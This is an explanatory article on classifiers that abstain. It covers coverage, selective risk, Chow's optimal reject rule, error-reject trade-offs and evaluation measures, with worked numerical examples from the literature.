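# Selective prediction with abstention: correct, misclassified and unassured outputs in neural classifiers

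## What an abstaining classifier outputs and how the outputs are counted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might sort tumours into malignant and benign, or scanned handwriting into the ten digits. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, however blurred or strange. An abstaining classifier can return no label instead. Researchers study this option mainly for uses where a wrong label does more harm than a missing one. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, give job screening, predictive policing, medical diagnosis and credit scoring as examples.

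Each output of an abstaining classifier is correct if the label is right, misclassified if the label is wrong, or unassured if the classifier refuses to give a label. The term "unassured" is rare, and most papers use "rejected", "refused" or "abstained" to describe the inputs instead.

### From scores to refusals

A neural network for classification computes a raw score for each class. Its last step, the softmax function, converts the raw scores z into positive numbers that add up to one. With K classes, the output for class j is

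p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 to roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the largest output. A confidence score ranks predictions from most to least trustworthy. The usual choice is the largest output, 0.66 here, which Ruggieri and Pugnana call the softmax response.

To let a classifier abstain, the designer sets a threshold on the confidence score. The classifier returns its label if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. The input above gets its label at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) describes such a classifier as a pair of functions, a prediction function f that produces the label and a selection function g that equals 1 when the score reaches the threshold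 and 0 otherwise.

Reading a softmax score as the probability that the label is right is risky. The scores must add up to one across the listed classes, so a dog-breed network spreads the full amount over dog breeds even when the photograph shows a teapot. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) describes the scores as poorly calibrated and generally overconfident, meaning that predictions with a score of 0.9 tend to be right less than 90% of the time. Refusal by threshold can still work despite much of this miscalibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were too high but the order stayed the same, a higher threshold would produce the same refusals.

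### Three counts, three ratios

Suppose an evaluator runs N test inputs with known true classes through the classifier and counts C correct outputs, M misclassified outputs and U unassured outputs. The three counts add up to N. The standard ratios follow directly:

- Coverage is the share of all inputs that receive a label: (C + M) / N.
- Selective risk is the share of labelled outputs that are wrong: M / (C + M).
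- Generalized risk is the share of all inputs that receive a wrong label: M / N.

Generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage. Ruggieri and Pugnana define coverage and selective risk as expected values over the population of inputs. The ratios above estimate those values from a test set, with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Readers can recover all three counts from N, coverage and selective risk, but not from N and only one of the two ratios.

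Take a made-up network that labels 1,000 inputs without ever refusing and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. Three rising thresholds then give these results:

| Threshold | Correct | Misclassified | Unassured | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Low | 860 | 40 | 100 | 90% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Middle | 740 | 10 | 250 | 75% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
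| High | 498 | 2 | 500 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The selective and generalized risks differ more as coverage falls, and at the high threshold the selective risk is double the generalized risk. A doctor judging a label she has been given needs the selective risk, since the refused cases don't help her judge that label. The generalized risk is the one a hospital needs to estimate how many patients per thousand will get a wrong label.

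Generalized risk and selective risk also behave differently when the threshold moves. Raising the threshold can only remove labels, so the number of wrong labels never grows and generalized risk never rises. But selective risk can rise. If the network at the middle threshold refused another 100 inputs, all of which it had classified correctly, it would have 640 correct and 10 misclassified outputs, and its selective risk would rise from 1.3% to 1.5%. A classifier that refuses every input has a generalized risk of zero, but its selective risk is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

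*Neural Network-based Classification of Crystal Symmetries from X-Ray Diffraction Patterns* (2018) reports an accuracy of around 82% on experimental data at a confidence threshold of 0.45, with half the data left unclassified. Per 100 inputs, that is about 41 correct, 9 misclassified and 50 unassured. The selective risk, the share of labelled outputs that are wrong, is about 18%, which is high for a network that leaves half its inputs unclassified. *Playing it Safe* (2019) tests a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reports 68.2% correct, 1.8% wrong and 30% abstained. Its selective risk is therefore about 2.6%. Quoting only the 1.8% would be accurate, but it would make the network look too good next to papers that divide errors by labelled outputs.

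### What the refusals hide

Some refusals stop an error and others throw away a right answer, and the count U mixes the two. Separating them requires the label that the classifier would have returned without the threshold. Comparing that label with the true class splits the refusals into errors caught and withheld correct predictions. At the middle threshold the 1,000 inputs fall into the following table:

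| | Underlying label right | Underlying label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 740 correct outputs | 10 misclassified outputs | 750 |
| Refused | 160 withheld correct predictions | 90 errors caught | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

An ideal classifier would abstain on all 100 errors and no correct predictions. At the low threshold, the network also abstains on 100 inputs, but it misclassified 60 of them and classified 40 correctly. At the high threshold, it abstains on 98 errors and 402 correct predictions.

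In *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015), Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević build their measures on these four groups. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli arrive at the same table from safety engineering in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023). They put a "safety wrapper" around an existing classifier to block suspect labels before they reach the rest of the system, and they call the blocked outputs omissions. They reason that a system can easily detect a missing output and react to it, whereas a wrong label looks like any other label.

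The two papers define accuracy with different denominators. Zoppi and colleagues divide correct outputs by all inputs, so the accuracy of the network above drops from 90% to 74% at the middle threshold. Under this definition, a wrapper can never be more accurate than the bare classifier, because a threshold only moves inputs from the table's upper row to its lower row and leaves the column totals unchanged. Condessa and colleagues divide correct outputs by labelled inputs only. They call the result nonrejected accuracy, which equals one minus the selective risk, and it rises to 98.7% for the same network. The papers also measure wrong labels differently, since the "residual misclassification probability" of Zoppi and colleagues is the generalized risk rather than the selective risk.

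The lower row of the table is also less reliable than the upper one, because it depends on labels that were withheld. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), analysed a large test of machines that read handwritten digits. For comparison, Geist classified 10,000 of the images himself, entering a question mark whenever a digit seemed ambiguous. The reported error rates imply 9,843 correct answers, 35 wrong ones and 122 question marks. A question mark is never the right digit, so all 122 counted as errors without refusals and as caught errors with them, and he appeared to withhold no correct predictions. But Geist and Wilkinson point out that random guessing would have got about a tenth of the question marks right, or 12 images, and that choosing between the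 two most likely digits might have got as many as half right, or 61. The number of withheld correct predictions is therefore 0, 12 or 61, depending on how the underlying labels are chosen, while the three-way count stays the same. One of the competing machines deliberately did what Geist had done, using an illegal character as the underlying label for 90% of the images it refused.

The same uncertainty arises when two networks share the decision. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, paired networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, and accepted a label only when both networks agreed. One pairing combined a fully connected network with a convolutional network, which alone were right on 98.40% and 99.58% of images respectively. Together they labelled 9,823 images correctly (98.23%) and 19 wrongly (0.19%),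 and left 158 "undecided" (1.58%). Measured against the convolutional network, the 158 refusals consist of 135 withheld correct predictions and 23 errors caught. Measured against the fully connected network, they consist of 17 and 141, so the same refusals look far more useful. The evaluator therefore needs to state which classifier supplies the underlying labels for a four-part table. For a network with a built-in "abstain" class, like the one in *Playing it Safe*, the evaluator has to choose a substitute label, such as the best-scoring class apart from "abstain", before constructing the table.

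### Three meanings of "true positive"

Doran and Reif call a correct output a true positive and a misclassified output a false positive. They argue that most neural classifiers have no true negatives, because they have no "don't know" output and so label every input, rightly or wrongly. In functional safety, their field, a false positive is the dangerous failure, and refusals form a separate group outside the positives.

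Readers with a medical or statistical background will expect "positive" to have its meaning from binary detection, where the classifier reports the condition it is looking for, such as a disease. In that usage, a healthy patient labelled "healthy" is a true negative, and a diseased patient labelled "healthy" is a false negative. The three-way count would call the healthy patient a true positive and the diseased patient a false positive.

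Research on failure detection gives "positive" another meaning. The task there is to predict whether the classifier's own label is right, and a positive is a correct prediction. *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty* (Li, Zheng and Zhang, 2021) counts a correct label with low uncertainty as a true positive and a wrong label with low uncertainty as a false positive. These two categories match the three-way count, but the paper also divides the refusals into false negatives, where the withheld label was correct, and true negatives, where it was wrong.

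| Case | Three-way count | Binary detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, labelled diseased | True positive | True positive | True positive |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | True positive | True negative | True positive |
| Healthy, labelled diseased | False positive | False positive | False positive |
| Diseased, labelled healthy | False positive | False negative | False positive |
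| Refused, underlying label right | Unassured | No standard entry | False negative |
| Refused, underlying label wrong | Unassured | No standard entry | True negative |

The phrase "false positive rate" is even more ambiguous, because its denominator changes along with its meaning. At the middle threshold, the network has 10 misclassified outputs, which is 1% of all inputs and 1.3% of the inputs it labels. Li and colleagues divide by all wrong predictions, including those the network withholds, which gives 10 out of 100, or 10%. In binary detection, the denominator is the number of healthy people, which the 1,000-input example does not specify.

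Binary detection has no standard entry for a refusal, so the share of disease cases a classifier finds depends on whether refused cases are counted. For example, a classifier might label 40 of 50 diseased patients as diseased and 2 as healthy, and refuse to label the other 8. It finds 40 of 42 (95%) if the refusals are excluded, and 40 of 50 (80%) if they are included.

The fair figure depends on what happens to the 8 refused patients. If a refusal sends the patient to a doctor or to another test, the patient has not been missed yet, though the follow-up takes time and staff. The figure should then cover the whole pathway. If the doctor recognises 7 of the 8, the classifier and the doctor together find 47 of 50, or 94%. If nobody follows up, the refused patients go home untreated, just like patients wrongly labelled "healthy", and all 8 count as missed. The same applies if the follow-up comes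 too late to help. Anyone who leaves refused disease cases out of the missed count should be able to say who examines those patients next.

Counting abstentions separately from errors matters for methods that promise a low error rate for each class. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) sets a separate error target for each of two classes, 5% each in one experiment on machine-fault data, and accepts abstentions in order to control both kinds of error. It reports abstentions as a separate quantity, "ambiguity". A disease detector of this type could meet a 5% target for missed cases and still leave many diseased patients without a label.

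### Where the idea began, and its many names

The idea of abstaining comes from machines that read printed characters, which could be corrupted by worn printing and by noise in the reading device. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer either assigns weights to the consequences of the system's decisions and minimises the expected loss, or fixes a rejection rate and minimises the error rate at that rate. *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, in the online computer vision bibliography VisionBib, credits this paper with introducing rejection to classification. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

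Researchers continued to test rejection methods on character recognition for decades. In the digit test that Geist and Wilkinson analysed, participants could submit a file of zeros and ones marking which images to score as rejects, or a file of confidence scores that determined the order in which the scorers rejected images. The plotted error rate was the number of wrong labels divided by the number of accepted images, which is now called selective risk. In another NIST report, *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson compared a simple threshold on a neural network's strongest output with a second network that learned to accept or reject the first network's labels. Modern systems still use both designs. Broader interest in neural networks that abstain is more recent. Hasan and colleagues searched the literature in January 2023,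 kept 76 papers for review and found that activity peaked after 2016.

Neither the method nor its refusals have a standard name. The method is called selective classification, selective prediction, classification with a reject option, learning to reject, or abstaining machine learning. Refusals are called "undecided" or "uncertain" in Doran and Reif, omissions in Zoppi and colleagues, and "unclassified" in the crystal work. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Wevde (2025) have the network return "not known" when its softmax output is too far from the typical output for the class.

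"Rejected" is the most common of these words and the easiest to misread. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) gives "Is this person creditworthy?" as an example of a classification task. In a paper on abstention, a rejected applicant is someone for whom the classifier returned no label, and who may well be creditworthy, whereas a bank would use the term for someone the classifier labelled a bad risk.

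## Why fewer misclassifications usually cost more refusals

Each rise in the threshold left the made-up network of 1,000 inputs with fewer errors and more refusals. The two counts move in opposite directions because a threshold acts on scores, and labels with the same score are a mixture of right and wrong ones. Suppose a label has probability p of being right. Refusing it removes 1 − p misclassified outputs and p correct outputs on average, so each error avoided costs

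p / (1 − p)

correct outputs. A hundred labels with p = 0.9 contain about 10 errors, and a threshold that removes those 10 also removes the 90 correct labels around them.

| Probability p that the label is right | Errors avoided per 100 refusals | Correct outputs lost per 100 refusals | Correct outputs lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
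| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 99 |

With two classes, the likelier class is right at least half the time, so a classifier that picks it loses, on average, at least one correct output for each error it avoids by refusing. With ten classes, the likeliest class may have a probability barely above 0.1, and refusing such an input loses only about 0.11 correct outputs per error avoided.

Errors are cheapest to avoid among the least reliable labels, so the best rule refuses those first. Take a rule that refuses an input with p = 0.9 and labels another with p = 0.6. Swapping the two leaves the number of refusals unchanged and cuts the expected number of errors from 0.4 to 0.1. The same swap improves any rule that refuses one label and returns a less reliable one, so the best rule for a given number of refusals is a threshold on p. Once it has removed the cheap errors, only expensive ones are left. The 1,000-input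 example follows this pattern:

| Change of threshold | New refusals | Errors avoided | Correct outputs lost | Share of refused labels that were right | Correct outputs lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to low | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Low to middle | 150 | 30 | 120 | 80% | 4 |
| Middle to high | 250 | 8 | 242 | 96.8% | 30.25 |

### Chow's rule

How readily a classifier should refuse depends on how much worse a wrong label is than a refusal. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong label and c for a refusal, where c is between 0 and 1. Under the optimum rule that Chow published in 1970, the classifier refuses an input if its most likely class has a probability below 1 − c, and otherwise returns that class.

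Returning a label with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the best label to return is the most likely class. Refusing has a loss of c, which is less than 1 − p exactly when p is below 1 − c. The two losses are equal at p = 1 − c. The decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input minimizes the total expected loss.

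If a wrong label costs $200 to fix and a manual check costs $10, then c is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. At that threshold, avoiding one error takes 20 refusals on average, and the 20 checks cost $200, the same as the error. If correct labels also have a cost, c becomes (refusal cost − correct-label cost) / (error cost − correct-label cost), the ratio given in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018).

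The rule also works for a classifier that doesn't always pick the most likely class. In *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, Soen (2025) states it for a fixed model and any measure of loss. The model refuses an input when its expected loss on that input is at least c. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right label has a loss of 0, the expected loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability that this model's label is right.

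### The slope of the error-reject curve

Plotting the share of all inputs that get a wrong label (the generalized risk) against the share refused gives the error-reject curve. Chow found a simple formula for its slope, which follows from two integrals in Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Let w be the probability that the label is right, let f(w) be the density of w over all inputs, and let the classifier refuse whenever w is below t. Then

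- refusal rate: R(t) = ∫ f(w) dw, over all w below t
- error rate: E(t) = ∫ (1 − w) f(w) dw, over w from t to 1

Raising t slightly changes R at the rate f(t) and E at the rate −(1 − t) f(t). Dividing the second by the first gives

dE / dR = −(1 − t)

Raising the threshold t slightly refuses the inputs right at the threshold, and a share 1 − t of them would have been errors. The slope of errors against refusals is therefore −(1 − t). Ten more refusals avoid five errors at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.99 it takes a hundred more to avoid one. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) derives the same slope and describes the trade-off as most effective at the start and less rewarding as the desired error falls. Chow's rule sets t to 1 − c, where c is the cost of a refusal relative to an error. The slope there is −c, so one more refusal would avoid c errors, which exactly offsets its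 cost.

Chow noted that the formula can also be used to compute the error rate from the refusal rate alone. Each slice of inputs between two thresholds contains a known share of errors, so adding up the slices above the current threshold gives the errors that remain. In the 1,000-input example, the 250 inputs between the middle and high thresholds contribute 250 × 0.032 = 8 errors and the 500 above the high threshold contribute 2, for a total of 10 errors at the middle threshold. Counting refusals doesn't require true labels, so an engineer with exact probabilities could estimate the error rate on unlabelled data.

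Exact probabilities also limit how often a classifier refuses. The classifier would have at least a 1 − t chance of misclassifying each input it refuses, so its error rate without refusals is at least (1 − t) R(t). Hellman and Raviv use this inequality to show that the refusal rate is at most the error rate without refusals divided by 1 − t. A classifier that would be wrong on 1% of inputs without refusals can refuse at most 10% of them at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.99, the bound is 100% and no longer limits refusals.

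These results require the true probability that each label is right, but a real network only estimates it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose the scores for cats are accurate and the scores for dogs are 0.1 too high. A shared threshold of 0.9 then refuses cat labels with a true probability below 0.9, but dog labels only when theirs is below 0.8. Near these cutoffs, avoiding one error means refusing about nine correct outputs among the cats but only four among the dogs. Refusing fewer cats and more dogs would therefore avoid the same number of errors with fewer refusals.

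More thresholds also mean more combinations to choose from. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) looks for combinations that refuse as many errors and as few correct labels as possible. It discards any combination if another is better on one aim and no worse on the other. Among the remaining combinations, refusing more errors means refusing more correct labels, so choosing one still requires a judgement about how bad an error is compared with refusing a correct label.

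### Poor rankings and better classifiers

Raising the threshold never adds misclassified outputs, but it increases selective risk whenever the newly refused labels have a lower error rate than all the labels returned before.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, two of them wrong, and a score ranks both errors at the top. Refusing the bottom five removes five correct labels and no errors, so the selective risk rises from 20% (two in ten) to 40% (two in five). With a random score, refusing five would remove one error and four correct labels on average, leaving the expected selective risk at 20%. A perfect score would rank both errors at the bottom, so refusing just two predictions would reduce the risk to zero. The classifier returns the same ten labels in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking.

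Real rankings usually fall between random and perfect because of how networks learn their scores. Geist and Wilkinson fitted a three-parameter curve to the results of the digit-reading machines at refusal rates from 0 to 15%. The curve fitted very well, and they concluded that it corresponded to an inherently inefficient rejection process.

The trade-off holds for a fixed classifier with a fixed score, and replacing either can lower both errors and refusals. The old network labelled 740 of the 1,000 inputs correctly, mislabelled 10 and refused 250, while a better network might label 850 correctly, mislabel 5 and refuse 145. More information about each input can also lower both. Hellman and Raviv consider a classifier that receives n independent observations of the same object, such as repeated readings from a noisy sensor. At a fixed threshold, their upper bounds on the error and refusal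 rates both shrink exponentially as n grows.

A better score for deciding which inputs to refuse can help even if the labels stay the same. Wiener and El-Yaniv developed one in *Agnostic Selective Classification* for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary. The traditional method refuses inputs close to the boundary. Their method approximates a different test, which Balsubramani (2015) explains in the survey *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*. The test trains a second classifier that must give the input the opposite label. If the second classifier fits the training data almost as well as the first, the data give little reason to prefer either label, and the first classifier should refuse the input. In Wiener and El-Yaniv's experiments, the approximation consistently outperformed distance from the boundary.

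### Two classes and two thresholds

A binary disease detector with one decision threshold labels everyone who scores above it diseased and everyone below it healthy. Raising the threshold corrects some false positives (healthy people labelled diseased) but also turns some detected cases into false negatives. The detector never refuses to label anyone, so moving the threshold can only trade false positives for false negatives.

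A second threshold opens a refusal zone between the two labels. Take a made-up test of 1,000 people, 100 of them diseased, where the score estimates the probability of disease:

| Score | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 805 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 37 | 13 |
| 0.9 and above | 38 | 2 |

| Decision rule | False positives | False negatives | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
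| Diseased from 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Diseased from 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Diseased from 0.9 | 2 | 62 | 0 |
| Healthy below 0.5, diseased from 0.9 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Healthy below 0.1, diseased from 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 150 |

Moving the single threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids 13 false positives and adds 37 false negatives. Keeping the lower threshold at 0.5 and adding an upper one at 0.9 avoids the same 13 false positives, but leaves the 37 diseased people unclassified instead of labelling them healthy. This loses 37 correct outputs to avoid 13 errors, or about 2.8 correct outputs per error avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens next to the 50 refused people.

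Chow's rule sets both thresholds if the two kinds of error cost the same. If a refusal costs c times as much as an error, the detector labels a person diseased when the probability of disease is above 1 − c, healthy when it is below c, and refuses in between. The refusal zone runs from 0.2 to 0.8 at c = 0.2 and disappears at c = 0.5, where a forced choice never has a higher expected cost than a refusal. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the rule only needs to know whether the probability is above or below each threshold. With c = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same label. They therefore replace probability estimates with two classifiers, one trained to answer "diseased" only when the probability is above 1 − c and the other only when it is above c. The system returns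 a label if the two agree and refuses if they don't.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that the refusal zone becomes lopsided if the two kinds of error have different costs. Let q be the probability of disease, and suppose a false positive costs 10, a missed case 100 and a refusal 2. Labelling someone diseased costs 10(1 − q) on average, which is less than a refusal only when q is above 0.8. Labelling someone healthy costs 100q on average, which is less than a refusal only when q is below 0.02. The classifier therefore refuses to label anyone whose q is between 0.02 and 0.8.

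Guan and colleagues read the same two thresholds off a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of diseased people labelled diseased against the share of healthy people labelled diseased as a single threshold moves. Each threshold is a point on the curve, and the gaps between the two points are the shares of diseased and healthy people that the detector refuses to label. In the example, 75% of diseased people score above 0.5 and 38% score above 0.9, so the detector refuses the 37% in between. For healthy people, the shares are 1.7% and 0.2%, and it refuses about 1.4%.

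A limit on the overall refusal rate can hide a large difference in refusal rates between classes. Guan and colleagues compared a method that limits overall refusals with their own, which sets a limit for each class. They used an abalone dataset with 335 positives and 3,842 negatives, among others. With an overall limit of 30% and equal error costs, the first method refused 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives. With a limit of 30% for each class, their method refused 28% and 29%. Their method needs no error costs, but the user has to decide how many refusals of each class are acceptable.

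### A price, a cap or a floor

Refusing everything is a trivial way to avoid misclassifications, as Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, so a designer has to limit refusals somehow. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of stating the goal:

- Put a price on each refusal and minimise the total cost, as in Chow's rule.
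- Cap the selective risk and maximise coverage.
- Set a floor on coverage and minimise the selective risk.

Errors and refusals are hard to weigh against each other when they have different units, such as injuries and hours of staff time. A cap on selective risk suits a designer who must meet a safety target, and a floor on coverage suits a clinic whose doctors can review only 20% of cases. Franc and colleagues write that they know of no earlier formal definition of the goal with a coverage floor. However, Chow's 1957 option of a fixed rejection rate is nearly equivalent, because minimising errors at fixed coverage also minimises the selective risk.

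Franc and colleagues prove that each goal has an optimal rule of the same form. Let r(x) be the expected loss from labelling input x, which is 1 − p if every error counts equally. The rule labels the input if r(x) is below a cut-off, refuses if it is above, and labels with some fixed probability if the two are equal. The most likely class is the best label for each goal. If the classifier is fixed and doesn't always pick that class, a rule of this form is still optimal for deciding when to refuse.

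The random choice at the cut-off matters only when many inputs tie. To see it at work, suppose that all labels between two neighbouring thresholds in the 1,000-input example are equally reliable. There are then 100 inputs with p = 0.4, 150 with 0.8, 250 with 0.968 and 500 with 0.996. The three goals might give these results:

| Goal | Inputs labelled | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal costs 0.1 of an error | The top 750 | 1.3% |
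| Selective risk of at most 3% | The top 750 and about 73 of the 150, chosen at random | 3.0% |
| Coverage of at least 80% | The top 750 and 50 of the 150, chosen at random | 2.5% |

Under the 3% cap, the classifier returns some labels that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The cap applies to the average, so the many reliable labels offset the unreliable ones. This holds generally, because in Franc and colleagues' formula the cut-off on an individual label's risk is never stricter than the cap on the average. A patient who receives a label from a system with a 3% selective risk therefore can't assume that her own label has only a 3% chance of being wrong.

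The goals share the same form of rule but can require different cut-offs. A fixed penalty for refusals sets the cut-off directly, whereas under a cap on errors or a floor on coverage it depends on the whole population of inputs. If a hospital's scans become blurrier, a fixed penalty leads to more refusals at the same cut-off. Under a floor on coverage, the cut-off has to loosen and errors increase. Under a cap, it has to tighten until the average error is back within the limit, even if that means refusing scans that would be accepted under the fixed penalty. Finding the exact cut-off for a cap also requires the true probabilities of inputs and labels, which designers have to estimate from data.

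### Zero errors when the data contain no noise

If every label a classifier gives has some chance of being wrong, it can guarantee zero errors only by refusing every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a case where a classifier can label some inputs and still guarantee zero errors. They assume that the training labels contain no mistakes and that one classifier in a known collection is right on every input, though the learner doesn't know which one.

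Their strategy keeps every classifier that fits all the training data and returns a label only if they all agree. The perfect classifier is among them, so a unanimous label must be right. Suppose a machine part fails at or above some unknown whole number of degrees between 1 and 100. There are 100 candidate classifiers, one for each possible failure point. If one part survived at 40 degrees and another failed at 47, the remaining candidates put the failure point between 41 and 47. They all predict survival up to 40 degrees and failure from 47, but disagree from 41 to 46, so the strategy refuses to label those six temperatures.

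No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can label more inputs. If another strategy labelled an input on which the remaining classifiers disagree, one of them would give the opposite label. The data don't rule that classifier out, so it could be the perfect one, and the label would then be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a threshold on a confidence score does not produce this selection, which depends on agreement among classifiers.

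For a finite collection of H classifiers and m training examples, the refusal rate falls in proportion to 1/m. In the version that Balsubramani gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, it is at most

(H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 10,000. It holds for any input distribution, as long as the training examples and later inputs come from the same one.

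Infinite collections of classifiers have no such general guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with straight-line classifiers in which any strategy that guarantees zero errors must refuse practically every input. The inputs lie on two arcs, one for each class. A straight line can separate the arcs perfectly, but for almost any new point on an arc, some line that fits the training data puts it on the wrong side. El-Yaniv and Wiener do prove a coverage guarantee for inputs drawn from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

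Allowing a few errors can greatly reduce refusals. Balsubramani describes a related setting in which inputs arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order, and the learner receives the true label after each refusal. With a finite set of H classifiers, a learner that predicts only on unanimous agreement makes no errors and refuses at most H − 1 times. A relaxed method also receives the true label after each prediction, and it predicts with the majority if the minority is small enough. If it is allowed k errors, it refuses at most (k + 1) H^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million classifiers, the bound falls from 999,999 refusals with no errors to 2,000 with one error and 300 with two.

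These are upper limits, but the difference can be real. Suppose exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 binary digits is positive, and a learner has to find it. A learner that answers "negative" each time makes one error, when the positive string turns up, and then knows the answer. A learner that is not allowed any errors has to refuse until only one candidate is left, which takes 1,048,575 refusals in the worst case.

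## Measures at one threshold

A deployed classifier runs at one threshold, so its users need measures of its performance at that threshold. Accuracy on the inputs it labels is inadequate by itself, because raising the threshold can improve it simply by making the classifier abstain more often. In the 1,000-input example, if the threshold were so high that the classifier gave only its most confident label, and that label were right, it would be 100% accurate on the inputs it labelled while abstaining on the other 999.

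Evaluators therefore report coverage next to selective risk. These two numbers don't always show which of two classifiers is better, since one may have lower risk and the other higher coverage. Evaluators can fix one of the numbers, as a designer does when setting a minimum coverage or a maximum selective risk. Risk at fixed coverage is the selective risk of each classifier when all of them label the same share of inputs. Coverage at fixed risk is the largest share of inputs each classifier can label without exceeding a chosen selective risk. If the example classifier's selective risk may not exceed 5%, the low threshold is the best of its three, with 90% coverage.

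Comparing two classifiers at equal coverage gives the same winner whatever the penalty for a refusal, but comparing them at equal selective risk does not. At equal coverage, both refuse equally often, and the one with the lower selective risk returns more correct labels and fewer wrong ones. At equal selective risk, the one with higher coverage returns more wrong labels as well as more correct ones. Suppose two classifiers both have a selective risk of 2% on 1,000 inputs. One labels 500 and gets 10 wrong, and the other labels 900 and gets 18 wrong. The second makes 400 fewer refusals but 8 more errors, so it is better only if the penalty for a refusal is more than 2% of the penalty for an error. This break-even ratio always equals the shared selective risk.

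### Three measures from the four-part table

Let C be the correct outputs, M the misclassified outputs, D the errors caught and W the withheld correct predictions, out of N inputs. From these four groups, Condessa and colleagues define

- nonrejected accuracy = C / (C + M)
- classification quality = (C + D) / N
- rejection quality = (D / W) / ((M + D) / (C + W))

Nonrejected accuracy is one minus the selective risk. Classification quality is the share of all inputs for which the system either returns a correct label or withholds a wrong one. Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to correct labels among rejected inputs, divided by the same ratio among all inputs, so rejecting at random gives a value of about 1.

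At the middle threshold, classification quality is (740 + 90) / 1,000 = 0.83 and rejection quality is (90 / 160) / (100 / 900) = 5.06. The full results are:

| Threshold | C | M | D | W | Nonrejected accuracy | Classification quality | Rejection quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 1 (by definition) |
| Low | 860 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0.956 | 0.92 | 13.5 |
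| Middle | 740 | 10 | 90 | 160 | 0.987 | 0.83 | 5.06 |
| High | 498 | 2 | 98 | 402 | 0.996 | 0.596 | 2.19 |

The high threshold has the highest nonrejected accuracy, and therefore the lowest selective risk, while the low threshold has the highest classification quality. The rankings differ because withheld correct predictions don't count in selective risk but count as much as wrong labels in classification quality. Moving from the low to the middle threshold avoids 30 errors and loses 120 correct outputs. Selective risk improves, but classification quality falls by 90 / 1,000, or 0.09.

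Classification quality therefore includes a fixed penalty for refusals. Refusing an input raises it, on average, only if the label is more likely to be wrong than right. With two classes and accurate probabilities, the likelier label is never more likely to be wrong than right, so refusing can't raise the expected classification quality. Condessa and colleagues use the peak of classification quality to find where a system makes the most correct decisions, for example when labelling the pixels of an aerial image. Their formulas show that ranking operating points by classification quality matches Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of half an error, so the peak is the best place to run the system only if a refusal is about half as harmful as an error.

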